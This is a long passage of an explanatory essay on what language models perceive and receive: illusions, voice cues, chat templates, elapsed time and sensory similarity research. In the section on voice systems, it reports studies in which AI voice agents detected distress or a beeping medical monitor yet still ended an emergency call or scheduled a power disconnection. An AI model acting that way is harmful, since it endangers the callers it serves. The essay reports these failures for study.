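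*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models perceive an illusion or recall its usual answer by altering 27 classic illusions so that the usual answer became wrong. A model got credit only if it answered both "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?" correctly. GPT-5 scored 91.72% on the original illusions and 4.45% on the altered ones. On matching pictures without the elements that cause the illusion, its score fell from 96.55% to 52.24%. About half of the drop on the illusions could therefore come from trouble with small differences, while the rest appeared only when those elements were present.

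In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) drew 300 new pictures based on 25 illusions and showed them to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time to questions of fact, such as which line was actually longer. But it usually gave the illusory answer when asked which line looked longer, even if the prompt had just stated that the lines were equal. Reversing the parts of the drawing that cause the illusion also reversed many of the answers, so Sonnet was not simply repeating textbook answers.

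For some figures, though, it may have been. In the Kanizsa triangle, three discs with wedges cut out make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Turning the wedges outwards removes the effect for people, but both models still reported a triangle when Watanabe did this.

These results don't show whether newer models would pass the test that GPT-5 failed. Sonnet detected real differences of 10% almost every time, but Watanabe included those differences only in pictures without the illusion. Watanabe also collected no answers from people, and acknowledges that the models may have learned how people describe such figures.

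### From sound waves to embeddings

A microphone recording speech commonly measures air pressure 16,000 times a second, so ten seconds of sound make a waveform of 160,000 numbers. Most audio encoders start from a spectrogram, which gives the strength of different frequencies at each moment. The software might measure the strength of 80 frequency bands in a 25-millisecond window, then move the window forward by 10 milliseconds and repeat. Ten seconds of sound then yield about 1,000 lists of 80 numbers. The encoder combines neighbouring lists, for example into 250 embeddings, and a projector passes these to the language model.

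Some systems use learned audio units instead. A network learns to compress sound and rebuild it from a fixed list of short patterns, and the language model receives the numbers of those patterns, much as it receives token numbers for text. Gemma-4 12B, an open model from Google, projects short stretches of the waveform directly into the language model, without a separate audio encoder.

The training goal matters for audio as it does for images. Several audio encoders are based on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which learned to produce transcripts. "I'm fine" has the same transcript whether the speaker is calm or sobbing. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, found that Whisper's transcripts of a set of phone calls also left out 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 environmental sounds.

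*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) followed vocal signs of pain through this process. It used recordings of people who had put a hand in near-freezing or warm water, read out sentences unrelated to pain and then rated their pain aloud. Seven models judged whether each speaker was in pain. Their accuracy was 48.1 to 50.2% from the unrelated sentences, where guessing gives 50%, and 89.1 to 99.7% from the spoken ratings.

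In one of these models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a probe on the first part of the encoder could detect pain with 74.1% accuracy, so some of the signal had entered the model. Probes on later layers did worse, which would be expected if the encoder gradually lost information about the voice while keeping the words. However, Li and colleagues report no human scores, and a conventional classifier using 88 measurements of the sound reached only 65.7%, so the task may be hard for people too.

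### Whether models use the voice or only the words

A model can do well on many audio tests without using the voice, since a person who says "I am so happy" has already given away the answer. Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, therefore measured what the recording adds to its words:

$$S = O - T, \qquad H = AO - A$$

$O$ is accuracy with the original recording, $T$ with a synthetic voice reading the same words, $A$ with a written transcript, and $AO$ with both the transcript and the recording. If a model used only the words, $S$ and $H$ would both be close to zero.

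Some questions could be answered from the words alone, while others depended on patterns within the recording, such as which word the speaker stressed. On the second kind, 19 open models gained an average of 3.1 points on $S$ and 2.7 on $H$, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 26.4 and 22.6. The claim that audio models merely read transcripts therefore fairly describes many open models on these questions, but not Gemini.

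Peng and colleagues then looked for the missing information inside two open models. In Gemma-4 12B, a probe identified which of two stretches of speech had the higher pitch with 97.9% accuracy, while the model's own answers were right 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which has a separate encoder, showed a similar gap (88.0% against 54.3%), so leaving out the encoder had evidently not solved the problem. Further training of some of the models' layers raised their accuracy on questions about patterns in the recording from 35.4% to 66.2% and from 34.0% to 78.4%. Most of this improvement came from an increase in how much the recording helped the models, which suggests that they had been failing to use information they already had.

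How well a model interprets a voice also depends on what it is asked about. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026), six models scored between 44.7 and 99.3% on speaker identity from the voice alone, but only 13.5 to 21.1% on sarcasm. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on speech that conveyed emotion through tone while the words stayed neutral. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the emotion correctly 34.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

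People usually do better than audio models when both take the same test. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), listeners and models compared two clips for qualities such as the speaker's age or emphasis. People were right 79.2% of the time, and GPT-4o Audio, an older OpenAI model, was right 46.4% of the time. In *DEAF* (2026), listeners also outperformed the audio models on every task in which the sound and the words conflicted.

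A voice system may detect a vocal cue but not act on it. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had four commercial voice systems play an emergency dispatcher calling back a person who was crying but insisted that nothing was wrong. Every system ended the call in all five runs. When asked directly, three of the four could reliably say the speaker sounded distressed. In a second scenario, a frightened caller authorised a bank transfer. An instruction not to rely on the words alone led those three systems to escalate at least four of five such calls, but it made no difference to most dispatcher calls.

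Mangla found a similar gap across 183 scenarios with mostly synthetic voices. The four leading systems recognised vocal and background cues about as often as volunteers did (0.77 against 0.79, after correcting for guesses), but they carried out the routine request in 34% of the calls where the sound should have stopped them. In one call, a customer agreed to have the power cut off while a medical monitor beeped in the background. All four systems identified the monitor when asked, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway. For emotional cues, the systems did better than a pipeline that processed only the words, but only if the instructions stated the relevant rule. Some of these failures therefore happen after the system has detected a sound, when it has to decide what the sound means for the task.

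### Looking and listening again

Such failures are hard to attribute to a shortage of data, because even a single picture contains a fair amount. At 8 bits per number, the 224-by-224 image above takes up about 1.2 million bits. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate, scaled up from guinea pigs, that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. By this very rough comparison, the picture contains about as much data as a retina sends in an eighth of a second. The larger difference is that a person's eyes send data continuously and she can move them.

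People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so they move their eyes several times a second to see different things clearly. A typical image encoder that is separate from the language model processes the whole image at one resolution, without access to the user's question, so it can't keep extra detail in the part the question is about. The language model can give more weight to the patches from that part, but it can't restore detail the encoder left out.

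Zooming tools reduce this difference. The model writes a command with the coordinates of a region, a program cuts that region out of the original file and resizes it, and the result becomes new input. In the scanned page above, a crop of 448 by 448 pixels covers a square of about 3.8 centimetres. When the crop is shrunk to 224 by 224, the small x is about 8 pixels tall instead of one, which is often enough to read. Cropping could also help with counting, because the model could count one part of a crowded picture at a time. In the ring example, the models described counting by coordinates, but their totals were wrong and kept changing.

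A model with a zooming tool still has to choose the right region from a version of the image in which the relevant detail may be invisible. If the system kept only the shrunken copy, zooming just enlarges the blur. A crop also can't show the back of an object, whereas a person in the room can walk around it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' objection about bodily exploration still applies, because the tool works only within a picture that somebody else took.

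Many systems sample video as still frames at intervals. At one frame per second, a warning light that flashes for a fifth of a second has a one in five chance of appearing in the input. A tool that fetches more frames from a stored video can fix this, provided that something prompts the model to use it. A person watching the warning light views it continuously, though she may still miss the flash if she blinks or looks away.

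For sound, the counterpart of zooming would be replaying a passage or measuring it. Li and colleagues tried a simple form of measurement, adding values for the acoustic cues associated with pain to the prompt as text. Models given these values were up to 32 points better at identifying which of two recordings of the same speaker was made while the speaker was in pain.

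## What a model receives about the conversation, its setting and the time

Li and colleagues could help a model by writing voice measurements into its prompt because everything a model receives, including the conversation itself, ends up in one sequence. A chat on screen shows speech bubbles, names and sometimes the time of each message, but a fact about the conversation reaches the model only if something in the sequence conveys it.

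### A short chat as the model receives it

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the price of a share and then asks what 50 shares would cost. When the second question arrives, the model's input might contain these items, in this order:

| Content | Source |
|---|---|
| Instructions to act as a helpful assistant, and the date, Monday 14 September 2026 | Chat software |
| A note that this person prefers short answers | Chat software, which saved it after an earlier chat |
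| A question about the current price of the share | The person |
| A request to a price service | The model |
| The figure 182.40 | The price service |
| A sentence giving the price as $182.40 | The model |
| A question about the cost of 50 shares | The person |

Developers usually call the instructions at the top the system prompt. Special tokens mark where each item begins and ends and where it came from. In the format that OpenAI's guide describes for gpt-oss, a family of open models, each message starts with a marker and a label such as "user", "assistant" or the name of a tool. Further markers introduce the content and close the message. In one of the guide's examples, the reply "2 + 2 = 4." is the sequence of token numbers 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13, with marker 200008 before it and marker 200002 after it. To get a reply, the software ends the input with the opening marker and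 the label "assistant", and the model continues from there.

Other models use other markers, but a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The labels are the only direct record of who wrote what, and OpenAI (2024) specifies that the application sets them. A developer can put words that the model never produced under the label "assistant", and the input is then the same as if the model had produced them. If the model would have been unlikely to produce those words, that is a clue that they were inserted, but a person knows whether she has just spoken without needing clues.

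Some of what the model wrote is missing from later inputs. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to remove the written reasoning behind earlier replies once the model has given a final answer, except where the reasoning included tool calls. If the user asks how the model reached an answer it gave two messages ago, the reasoning may no longer be in the input. The model can still write a plausible account of it, based on the question and the answer.

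The saved note in the table, by contrast, adds information from outside the current chat. When a chatbot greets a returning user by name, software has usually put the name in its input. The model's weights need not have changed since the last chat.

The table doesn't include the user's location, her facial expression or how long she took to reply, though software can supply any of these to the model. In another of the guide's examples, the developer gives the model a function that returns the user's location, but the location enters the input only after the model calls the function. Other software might add a city or time zone to every message without showing this in the chat window. Users therefore can't reliably tell from the window what the model receives. A user may assume the model knows it is dark outside when it doesn't, or be surprised when it names her city.

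### Context and co-text

In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, the philosopher Durt applies to language models a distinction that some linguists make between co-text and context. Co-text is the text around a word. Context includes the relevant co-text and the situation in which people use the word, such as who is speaking, why, and what has just happened. "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, and a reader may not be able to tell which from the words alone.

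Durt argues that language models don't understand language because they have only co-text, and words gain meaning only through use in situations. A person can learn a new word from a dictionary, but only because she already knows some of the words in the definition, and she learned her first words in situations that already made some sense to her. A child who learns "cat", for example, is already familiar with the furry animal. Durt thinks a language model is in the position of someone who knows no Chinese and learns only how the characters in a Chinese book relate to one another. That person still wouldn't know what the book was about.

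People wrote the training text in real situations, so its patterns reflect those situations. A model that recombines the patterns can make up for a surprising amount of missing context, so he doesn't conclude that models merely parrot the text.

Durt quotes an opponent, the computer scientist Christopher Manning, who holds that meaning comes in degrees. In Manning's example, someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe knows part of what the word means. Durt replies that this works only for someone who already understands the other words. That is a fair answer to the example, but it leaves open whether a model could ever get from co-text to context.

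Durt argues that a language model couldn't gain context even with sensors and motors, because their data would be "more co-text", data that relates to other data. This step seems to me the weakest, because a brain also receives nerve signals that relate to other nerve signals, and nobody concludes that eyes add nothing to a person's context.

A thermometer reading in a model's input changes when the room gets warmer, unlike the word "warm" in an old novel. The reading therefore gives the model information about the room that the word doesn't, whether or not this link to the room is enough for understanding. Calling both of them "co-text", or surrounding text, obscures this difference.

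Even without Durt's conclusion, the distinction is useful for asking whether a given feature of a situation has been written into the co-text. Time is a good test case because it can be given in a single line of text.

### Why a pause leaves no trace

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's part in a conversation into an active state, in which it processes input and generates a reply, and a standby state, in which it computes nothing. During standby, the chat exists as stored data, and the processors that produced the last reply work on other people's requests. A server may keep some intermediate results to avoid repeating work, but these don't change in storage. When the next message arrives, the software adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

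A model receives the same input after a pause of three seconds as after a pause of three months, unless the input includes something that indicates the time. A person who dozes off in a chair can tell that time has passed from the different light, a stiff neck and perhaps an empty stomach, but a model gets no such cues. Developers can have a model run every hour or keep working on a task after the user leaves, but each run still depends on its input for information about the time.

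The most direct clue to the time is a timestamp on each message, which lets the model calculate elapsed time by subtraction. A single date in the system prompt is less reliable. In the sample code in OpenAI's guide, the date comes from a setting for when the conversation started, so a chat started on Monday and resumed on Thursday could still carry Monday's date if the software doesn't update it.

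The content of a message can also reveal a delay, for instance if the user writes that she is back from lunch, though people often return without saying so. A third clue is the amount of text. Wang and colleagues write the relation as

$$T_{\text{wall}} = T_{\text{tok}} \times V$$

where $T_{\text{tok}}$ is a number of tokens, $V$ is the time per token and $T_{\text{wall}}$ is the time on a clock. At 0.01 seconds per token, a reply of 500 tokens takes 5 seconds. This works tolerably for the model's own output if its speed is steady and it has some estimate of that speed. It fails for the user's messages, because she can think for an hour and type three words, or paste in ten pages in a second.

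### Judging time by the length of a text

Wang and colleagues tested whether models make this connection. They gave six open models 300 pairs of chatbot replies of very different lengths, told them that the same model had written both at a constant speed, and asked which had taken longer. Some versions also included token counts, and others included timestamps showing that the longer reply had taken less time, which made the shorter reply the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

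| Model | Text only | With token counts | With contradictory timestamps | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.8 | 92.7 | 26.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7 | 99.4 | 47.7 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.3 | 99.9 | 74.0 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (reasoning) | 87.9 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 91.5 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |

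Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can perceive the passage of time, but their results support only the narrower claim that models can use the fact that longer texts take longer to write. A person could do the same task with two printed transcripts, without having been present for either conversation. The cases where timestamps contradicted length are more informative, because the smaller models often relied on length even though the right answer was in their input.

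In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues added a plea for speed to 2,017 questions. This shortened replies by an average of 10.6% on common-sense questions, 8.4% on school mathematics and 5.5% on hard science questions, with little or no loss of accuracy. They call this "temporal empathy", but also offer a simpler explanation. The words "quick" and "brief" appear together in training text, so a model may shorten its reply without any link to time.

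Their third experiment was a game in which a model had to find a bomb on an 8-by-8 grid. Every token it wrote used up time on the countdown. Two of the four models wrote less per step as the time ran down. One was brief throughout, and the other cut its reasoning sharply after the first step even in a version without a countdown. The input stated the remaining seconds at every step, so the game tests how models respond to a displayed clock, not whether they can track time without one.

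### A share price three minutes or three days old

Suppose the person in the share example gets the price and asks three minutes later what 50 shares would cost. A sensible assistant could multiply $182.40 by 50 and answer $9,120. If she asks three days later, it should look up the price again. A model can get this wrong because its input contains no information about the delay, because it doesn't use that information, or because it uses it differently from how a person would.

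If nothing in the input shows how long ago the price was looked up, the model receives the same input after three minutes as after three days, so it computes the same probabilities for both. If it has a 30% chance of looking up the price again, it acts correctly 30% of the time after three days, when it should check again, and 70% of the time after three minutes, when it doesn't need to. Raising one figure lowers the other, and even a more intelligent model couldn't avoid this, because its input wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

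Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, measured the problem on a larger scale. They built 1,864 conversations on 76 topics, from airline baggage rules to stock trading, each ending with a question that the model could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. Every conversation had three versions with different delays before the last question. For fast-changing topics the delays averaged three seconds, three minutes and three hours, and for slow ones three minutes, three days and three months. At least five people judged each version, and Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 on which opinion was clear. They scored 18 models by

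$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b)$$

where $a$ is how often the model called the tool when people wanted it to, and $b$ is how often it answered directly when people wanted that. A model that calls the tool with the same probability $q$ in every case has $a = q$ and $b = 1 - q$, so its score is 50% whatever $q$ is.

Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%. A model can score slightly above 50% because the topic is a clue. For example, a stock price goes out of date faster than a baggage rule.

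No model scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. Cheng and colleagues then stated the delay outright, for example as "2 minutes passed". Most models did no better than with timestamps alone, and the few that improved gained at most 1 to 4%. Trouble subtracting times therefore can't be the main reason for the low scores, since the models made little use of the delay even when the input stated it.

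The reasoning that Qwen3 models wrote before acting fits this explanation. It contained a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases and any word about time in at most 16%. Written reasoning can leave out things that affected the answer, so this is weak evidence by itself.

Most models called tools more often when timestamps were present, both when people wanted a new call and when they didn't. A test that only removed the timestamps would show that they influence the output, and might suggest that the model takes the delay into account. Checking that requires keeping the timestamps and changing the length of the delay.

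Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even among cases with similar delays. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models treat the number of messages as a sign of how old the information is. In the share example, a model might look up the price again after exchanging many messages about something else in three minutes, but reuse the old price after three days without messages.

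A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time made almost no difference. Detailed rules with examples substantially helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, but not most of the others. After further training on some of the topics, five open models with at most 8 billion parameters improved greatly on the rest, so even small models can learn to use the delay. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 65% ceiling may not hold for newer ones. Developers can also avoid the problem by having software discard prices past a certain age.

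### Judging time as people do

A model can use the delay differently from a person without making a mistake. Looking up the radius of the Earth again after a few minutes wastes a call, but looking up a share price again after three minutes takes perhaps a second and gets a fresher figure, which someone about to place an order would want. Cheng and colleagues' score measures agreement with people's preferences, not whether the final answer was correct.

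Agreement with people matters more when a model's task is to predict how long something feels. Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, gave 60 people and 14 models pairs of short stories about events that lasted equally long, and asked which event felt longer. In one pair, Emily spends an evening doing household tasks in one story and watching a ceiling fan spin in the other. Psychologists have found that empty time feels longer than busy time over long periods, but shorter over a few seconds. The empty evening should therefore feel longer to Emily, while the busy story should feel longer to someone who spends a few seconds reading it.

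Bao and Srikumar tested five such illusions, each from the character's and the reader's point of view. People showed the predicted effect in 7 of the 10 conditions. The models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, went in the same direction in all seven, usually more strongly. Across all 10 conditions, they chose the predicted story 17 percentage points more often than people did. When judging pairs like Emily's from the character's point of view, people chose the empty period 70% of the time and models chose it 84% of the time.

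The models may have learned how people typically describe time and then given the typical answer more consistently than individuals do. Psychological research or a named theory appeared in 38.6% of Qwen3-32B's written reasoning, but the model chose the predicted story about as often when neither appeared. Noise in the human answers may also explain some of the difference, since people answered on first intuition and each story pair received only about five judgements per point of view. A company using a model in place of survey respondents, for example to find out how long a wait feels, could get the direction of an effect right but exaggerate its size.

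The stories only describe time, so people's answers too may partly reflect their beliefs about it. The question from the reader's point of view still separates people from models, because a person asked which event "felt longer to read and process" has just spent several seconds on each story. A language model can process all the tokens of both stories in parallel, and Bao and Srikumar matched the two closely in length. When a model answers that the busy story felt longer to read, it sounds like a report on its own reading, but Bao and Srikumar interpret it as a prediction of what a person would feel.

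## What training on text conveys about colour, sound and touch

The models in Bao and Srikumar's study could predict which evening would feel longer because people have written a great deal about boredom. People have also written about almost everything they see, hear and touch. A model trained only on text has never received colour as input, but it can learn that orange lies between red and yellow because how people write about colours depends on how the colours look to them.

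### How text places orange between red and yellow

Some texts state directly how colours are related, as when a painting manual explains that red and yellow make orange, but most of the evidence is indirect. People describe flames, sunsets and autumn leaves as red, orange or yellow but rarely as blue, so those three words often appear with the same nouns. Writers also commonly use the phrase "reddish orange" but not "bluish orange". Training tends to give similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts, which puts "orange" near both "red" and "yellow".

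Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an index into a table that a community shares. On their account, text contains the indices and the relations among them, while each reader's senses supply the table's contents. A reader who has seen a ripe orange can fill in its entry, but a model without sensors has to infer it from the neighbouring entries.

Colour words that often occur together don't always name colours that look alike. "Red" and "blue", for example, often appear together in writing about flags and political parties. So researchers have to measure how well text preserves the relations between colours.

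### Comparing two sets of similarities

A person's impression of orange and a model's embedding of "orange" share no units, but researchers can test whether both place orange closer to red than to blue. Representational similarity is the degree to which two systems agree about which pairs of items are more similar than others. To measure it, researchers collect people's similarity judgements for every pair of items, compute the distances between the model's embeddings or ratings for the same pairs, and correlate the two lists.

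Here is an example with four colours and six pairs, in which all the numbers are invented. People rate each pair from 0 (completely different) to 100 (identical). The model's embeddings have only two numbers each, where real ones have hundreds or thousands: red is (0, 0), orange (2, 1), yellow (1, 4) and blue (−2, −2). The distance between orange and yellow is then

$$\sqrt{(2-1)^2 + (1-4)^2} = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$$

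| Pair | Human similarity | Human rank | Model distance | Model rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red–orange | 85 | 1 | 2.24 | 1 | 0 |
| Orange–yellow | 75 | 2 | 3.16 | 3 | 1 |
| Red–yellow | 45 | 3 | 4.12 | 4 | 1 |
| Red–blue | 30 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 | 2 |
| Orange–blue | 15 | 5 | 5.00 | 5 | 0 |
| Yellow–blue | 10 | 6 | 6.71 | 6 | 0 |

Rank 1 is the most similar pair. Spearman's correlation, which uses only the ranks, is

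$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.83$$

where $d$ is the difference in rank and $n$ is the number of pairs. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Kendall's correlation, $\tau$, takes the rows two at a time and checks whether people and the model put them in the same order. They agree in 13 of the 15 comparisons and disagree in 2, so $\tau = (13-2)/15 \approx 0.73$. Kendall's figure is usually the lower of the two for the same data. A third measure, Pearson's $r$, uses the values themselves instead of the ranks.

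The invented model places orange between red and yellow, as people do. Its one mistake is putting red and blue too close together, which writing about flags might cause. But four colours are too few to rule out luck, because there are only 24 ways to assign four names to four points, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24.

A high correlation also can't show what red is like for a system, or whether it is like anything, because the score depends only on the distances between embeddings. Changing the sign of the first number in every embedding moves all the points to their mirror image but keeps every distance, so the score stays the same. Similarly, two people whose colour experiences were swapped in a way that kept all the distances would give identical ratings. The calculation uses the names of colours and no coloured objects, so a model with a perfect score still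 couldn't tell whether the jar on someone's table holds strawberry or apricot jam.

### Colour words and word counts

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, applied this method to 18 common English colour words. They used a survey in which 51 people had named 330 colour samples. They represented the colours in CIELAB, a system that describes each colour by its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. Distances in CIELAB correspond to how different two colours look. For each word, the researchers averaged the positions of the samples that people had given that name. They then compared the distances between these averages with the distances between the words' embeddings from BERT, a 2018 Google model, and two similar models, none of which had received images.

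When the words appeared in ordinary sentences, the best layer of BERT reached a Kendall correlation of 0.26, and the average over all layers was 0.20. These correlations are modest but probably not due to chance, because the correlation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. Both CIELAB and BERT put violet near purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive, black and grey. The agreement came mostly from such broad groups, and within a group the model did not consistently match the order that people see.

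Much of this structure is available without a neural network. Abdou and colleagues also counted which words occur within three words of each colour term, and those counts reached 0.17. In a related test, they predicted each colour's CIELAB position from the embeddings and subtracted the score the same procedure got with shuffled colours. BERT scored up to 0.76, and the simplest word counts scored 0.72.

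Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, argue that a network has not learned a structure if an equally simple formula could extract it directly from the data the network received. They point out that word counts already contain a rough picture of gender and geography. By that standard, only part of BERT's arrangement of colours counts as learned. But this makes the result stronger evidence of what text conveys, because the arrangement can be found by counting words.

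### Judgements about six kinds of sensation

Two years later, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the similarity ratings directly. They described two stimuli in text, for example with the computer codes for red and purple, and asked for a number. Every prompt included three human ratings as examples, out of 91 possible pairs for colour. The researchers averaged ten ratings per pair and correlated the averages with human data.

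| Sensation | Stimuli | Human data | Best Pearson correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | New | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | Published | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | Published | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | New | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | Published | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | Published | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

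The high figure for loudness is the least surprising. Loudness can be written in decibels, and subtracting one tone's value from another's gives a good idea of how alike they sound. For pitch, Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as especially similar, more so than notes that are closer together. The models' ratings also rose at the octave, which subtraction can't explain. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, its answers referred to octaves and harmonic relations. Music books discuss these at length, but few people write about how similar a bassoon sounds to an English horn, which may be why the figure for timbre was the lowest.

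For pitch and consonants, Marjieh and colleagues could check how well people agree with one another. They split the participants into halves and correlated the halves' average ratings, which gave 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants. GPT-4's figures are slightly higher, but this doesn't show that it agrees with people better than they agree with one another, because its ratings were compared with the average of all participants, which contains less noise than the average of half of them.

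A second experiment shows that the language of the text matters. Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the codes of 330 colours and a list of 15 colour names, in English and in Russian. Russian has separate basic words for darker and lighter blue, *siniy* and *goluboy*, and GPT-4 separated them much as Russian speakers do. GPT-4's most frequent choice was *siniy* for 18 colours and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. The codes were the same in both languages, so the difference between GPT-4's English and Russian answers must come from how speakers of each language write about colour. GPT-4 also overused some names, such as "turquoise", which it favoured for 46 colours, while English speakers favoured it for 15.

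### Whether models repeat published ratings

Copying can't be the main reason the models' ratings matched people's in Marjieh and colleagues' study. Psychologists publish their data, and developers train models on much of the internet, so the models might have read the human ratings in four of the six data sets. But Marjieh and colleagues had newly collected the ratings for pitch and consonants, and say that these could not have been in the training text. The models did no worse on those two data sets, and pitch had the highest correlation of all six.

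Even if the models had never read these particular ratings, they had surely read that notes an octave apart sound alike. This isn't a flaw in the test, because such descriptions are one of the ways text conveys facts about hearing. But a good score on pitch is weak evidence of what text conveys about sensations that people rarely describe.

Stanford (2025) described an experiment that asked people and GPT-3.5 for the colours of things with no settled colour, including the number three, anger and the made-up word "gricker". According to the study's abstract in Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?*, people with ordinary colour vision and colourblind people gave very similar answers. GPT's answers were consistent with one another but differed considerably from those of both groups. Results are better for familiar concepts. *Large Language Models Estimate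 Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (2026) reports that GPT-4's ratings of how strongly colours go with a broad range of concepts correlate strongly with people's. Both results would make sense if models do well on associations people have written about but poorly when they have to extend them to something new. However, GPT-3.5 is an old model, and its results are far from enough to support Stanford's suggestion that language models may never fully approximate human thinking.

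### Touch, smell and movement

Textbooks describe a neat geometry for colour and pitch. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, studied much more than these two properties by comparing ratings of about 4,400 English words. In two published collections, people had rated words on 18 features. Seven of these, such as how pleasant or how concrete a word is, are not about a particular sense. Six concern sensation: touch, hearing, smell, sight, taste and feelings inside the body. Five concern movement with parts of the body, such as the hands or the feet.

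Xu and colleagues changed "to what extent do you experience" to "to what extent do human beings experience" because ChatGPT's first responses to the questions about the senses were that it had no body. The ratings are therefore predictions about people, and a high score for the smell of "flower" is not a claim that ChatGPT has smelled one.

Xu and colleagues then counted the features on which a model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other, meaning there was no clear evidence that the model agreed less.

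| Model | Trained on images | Other features (of 7) | Sensation (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's title fairly summarises the results for three of these models but is too strong for GPT-4, whose touch ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's. The researchers also combined the features in each group and compared the distances between words, as in the colour example. For the two OpenAI models, the average correlation was only about 0.02 lower for sensation than for the seven other features, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the two Google models, both were more than 0.2 lower. Performance on the senses therefore depended a good deal on the model, while all four did worse on movement.

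The models may have memorised these ratings too, because both collections were public before the models were trained. But a model that had memorised them should have done as well on smell and movement as on pleasantness, so the uneven results suggest that the models mostly worked the ratings out. Xu and colleagues also repeated some of the tests with other collections and got mostly similar results, though those collections were public too.

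They suggest that the results on movement are poor either because people seldom describe how they move or because such knowledge depends on having a body. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how deeply sensory experience is already embedded in language. If it is deeply embedded, a low rating score may mean that a model has failed to use information in its training text.

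An experiment by Wu, Conde and colleagues, reported in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (2026), gives some support to that reading. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, arranged words by sensation and movement in a way that correlated only 0.19 with people's arrangement. After the researchers trained it further on human ratings of 2,358 words, the correlation on a separate set of 1,572 words rose to 0.72. Training on ratings of Dutch words brought the correlation for English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also raised the correlation for movement alone from 0.11 to 0.35.

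Retraining gave the model only more ratings from people, with no sensory input, and these ratings can't have provided direct information about words they didn't cover. For "shouter", the original model gave a flat profile, while the retrained one gave high ratings for hearing and for the mouth. It must already have had information about shouting from which it could derive this. The improvement was also narrow. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers about the same subject, its ratings hardly improved, so part of what it learned from people's ratings was how to do this particular task.

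Some low scores may arise because most words have almost nothing to do with taste or smell, so people's ratings cluster near zero and their order depends on tiny differences. Wu and colleagues suggest this is why taste improved least, to a correlation of 0.56. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that the larger GPT models' ratings are distributed much like people's, with similar averages and a similar share of words that belong mainly to one sense. These figures can overstate the similarity, because a model could match them and still rate many individual words wrongly.

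### Whether training on images helps

Xu and colleagues also examined what training on images adds. They measured how visual each feature was by how closely people's ratings for it correlated with their ratings for sight. Ratings for "easy to imagine", for example, correlate strongly with those for sight and barely with those for taste. The more visual a feature was, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and this relation accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement across features. In the comparison of PaLM and Gemini, it accounted for 26%. All the models were tested with text alone, so any benefit from images came from training.

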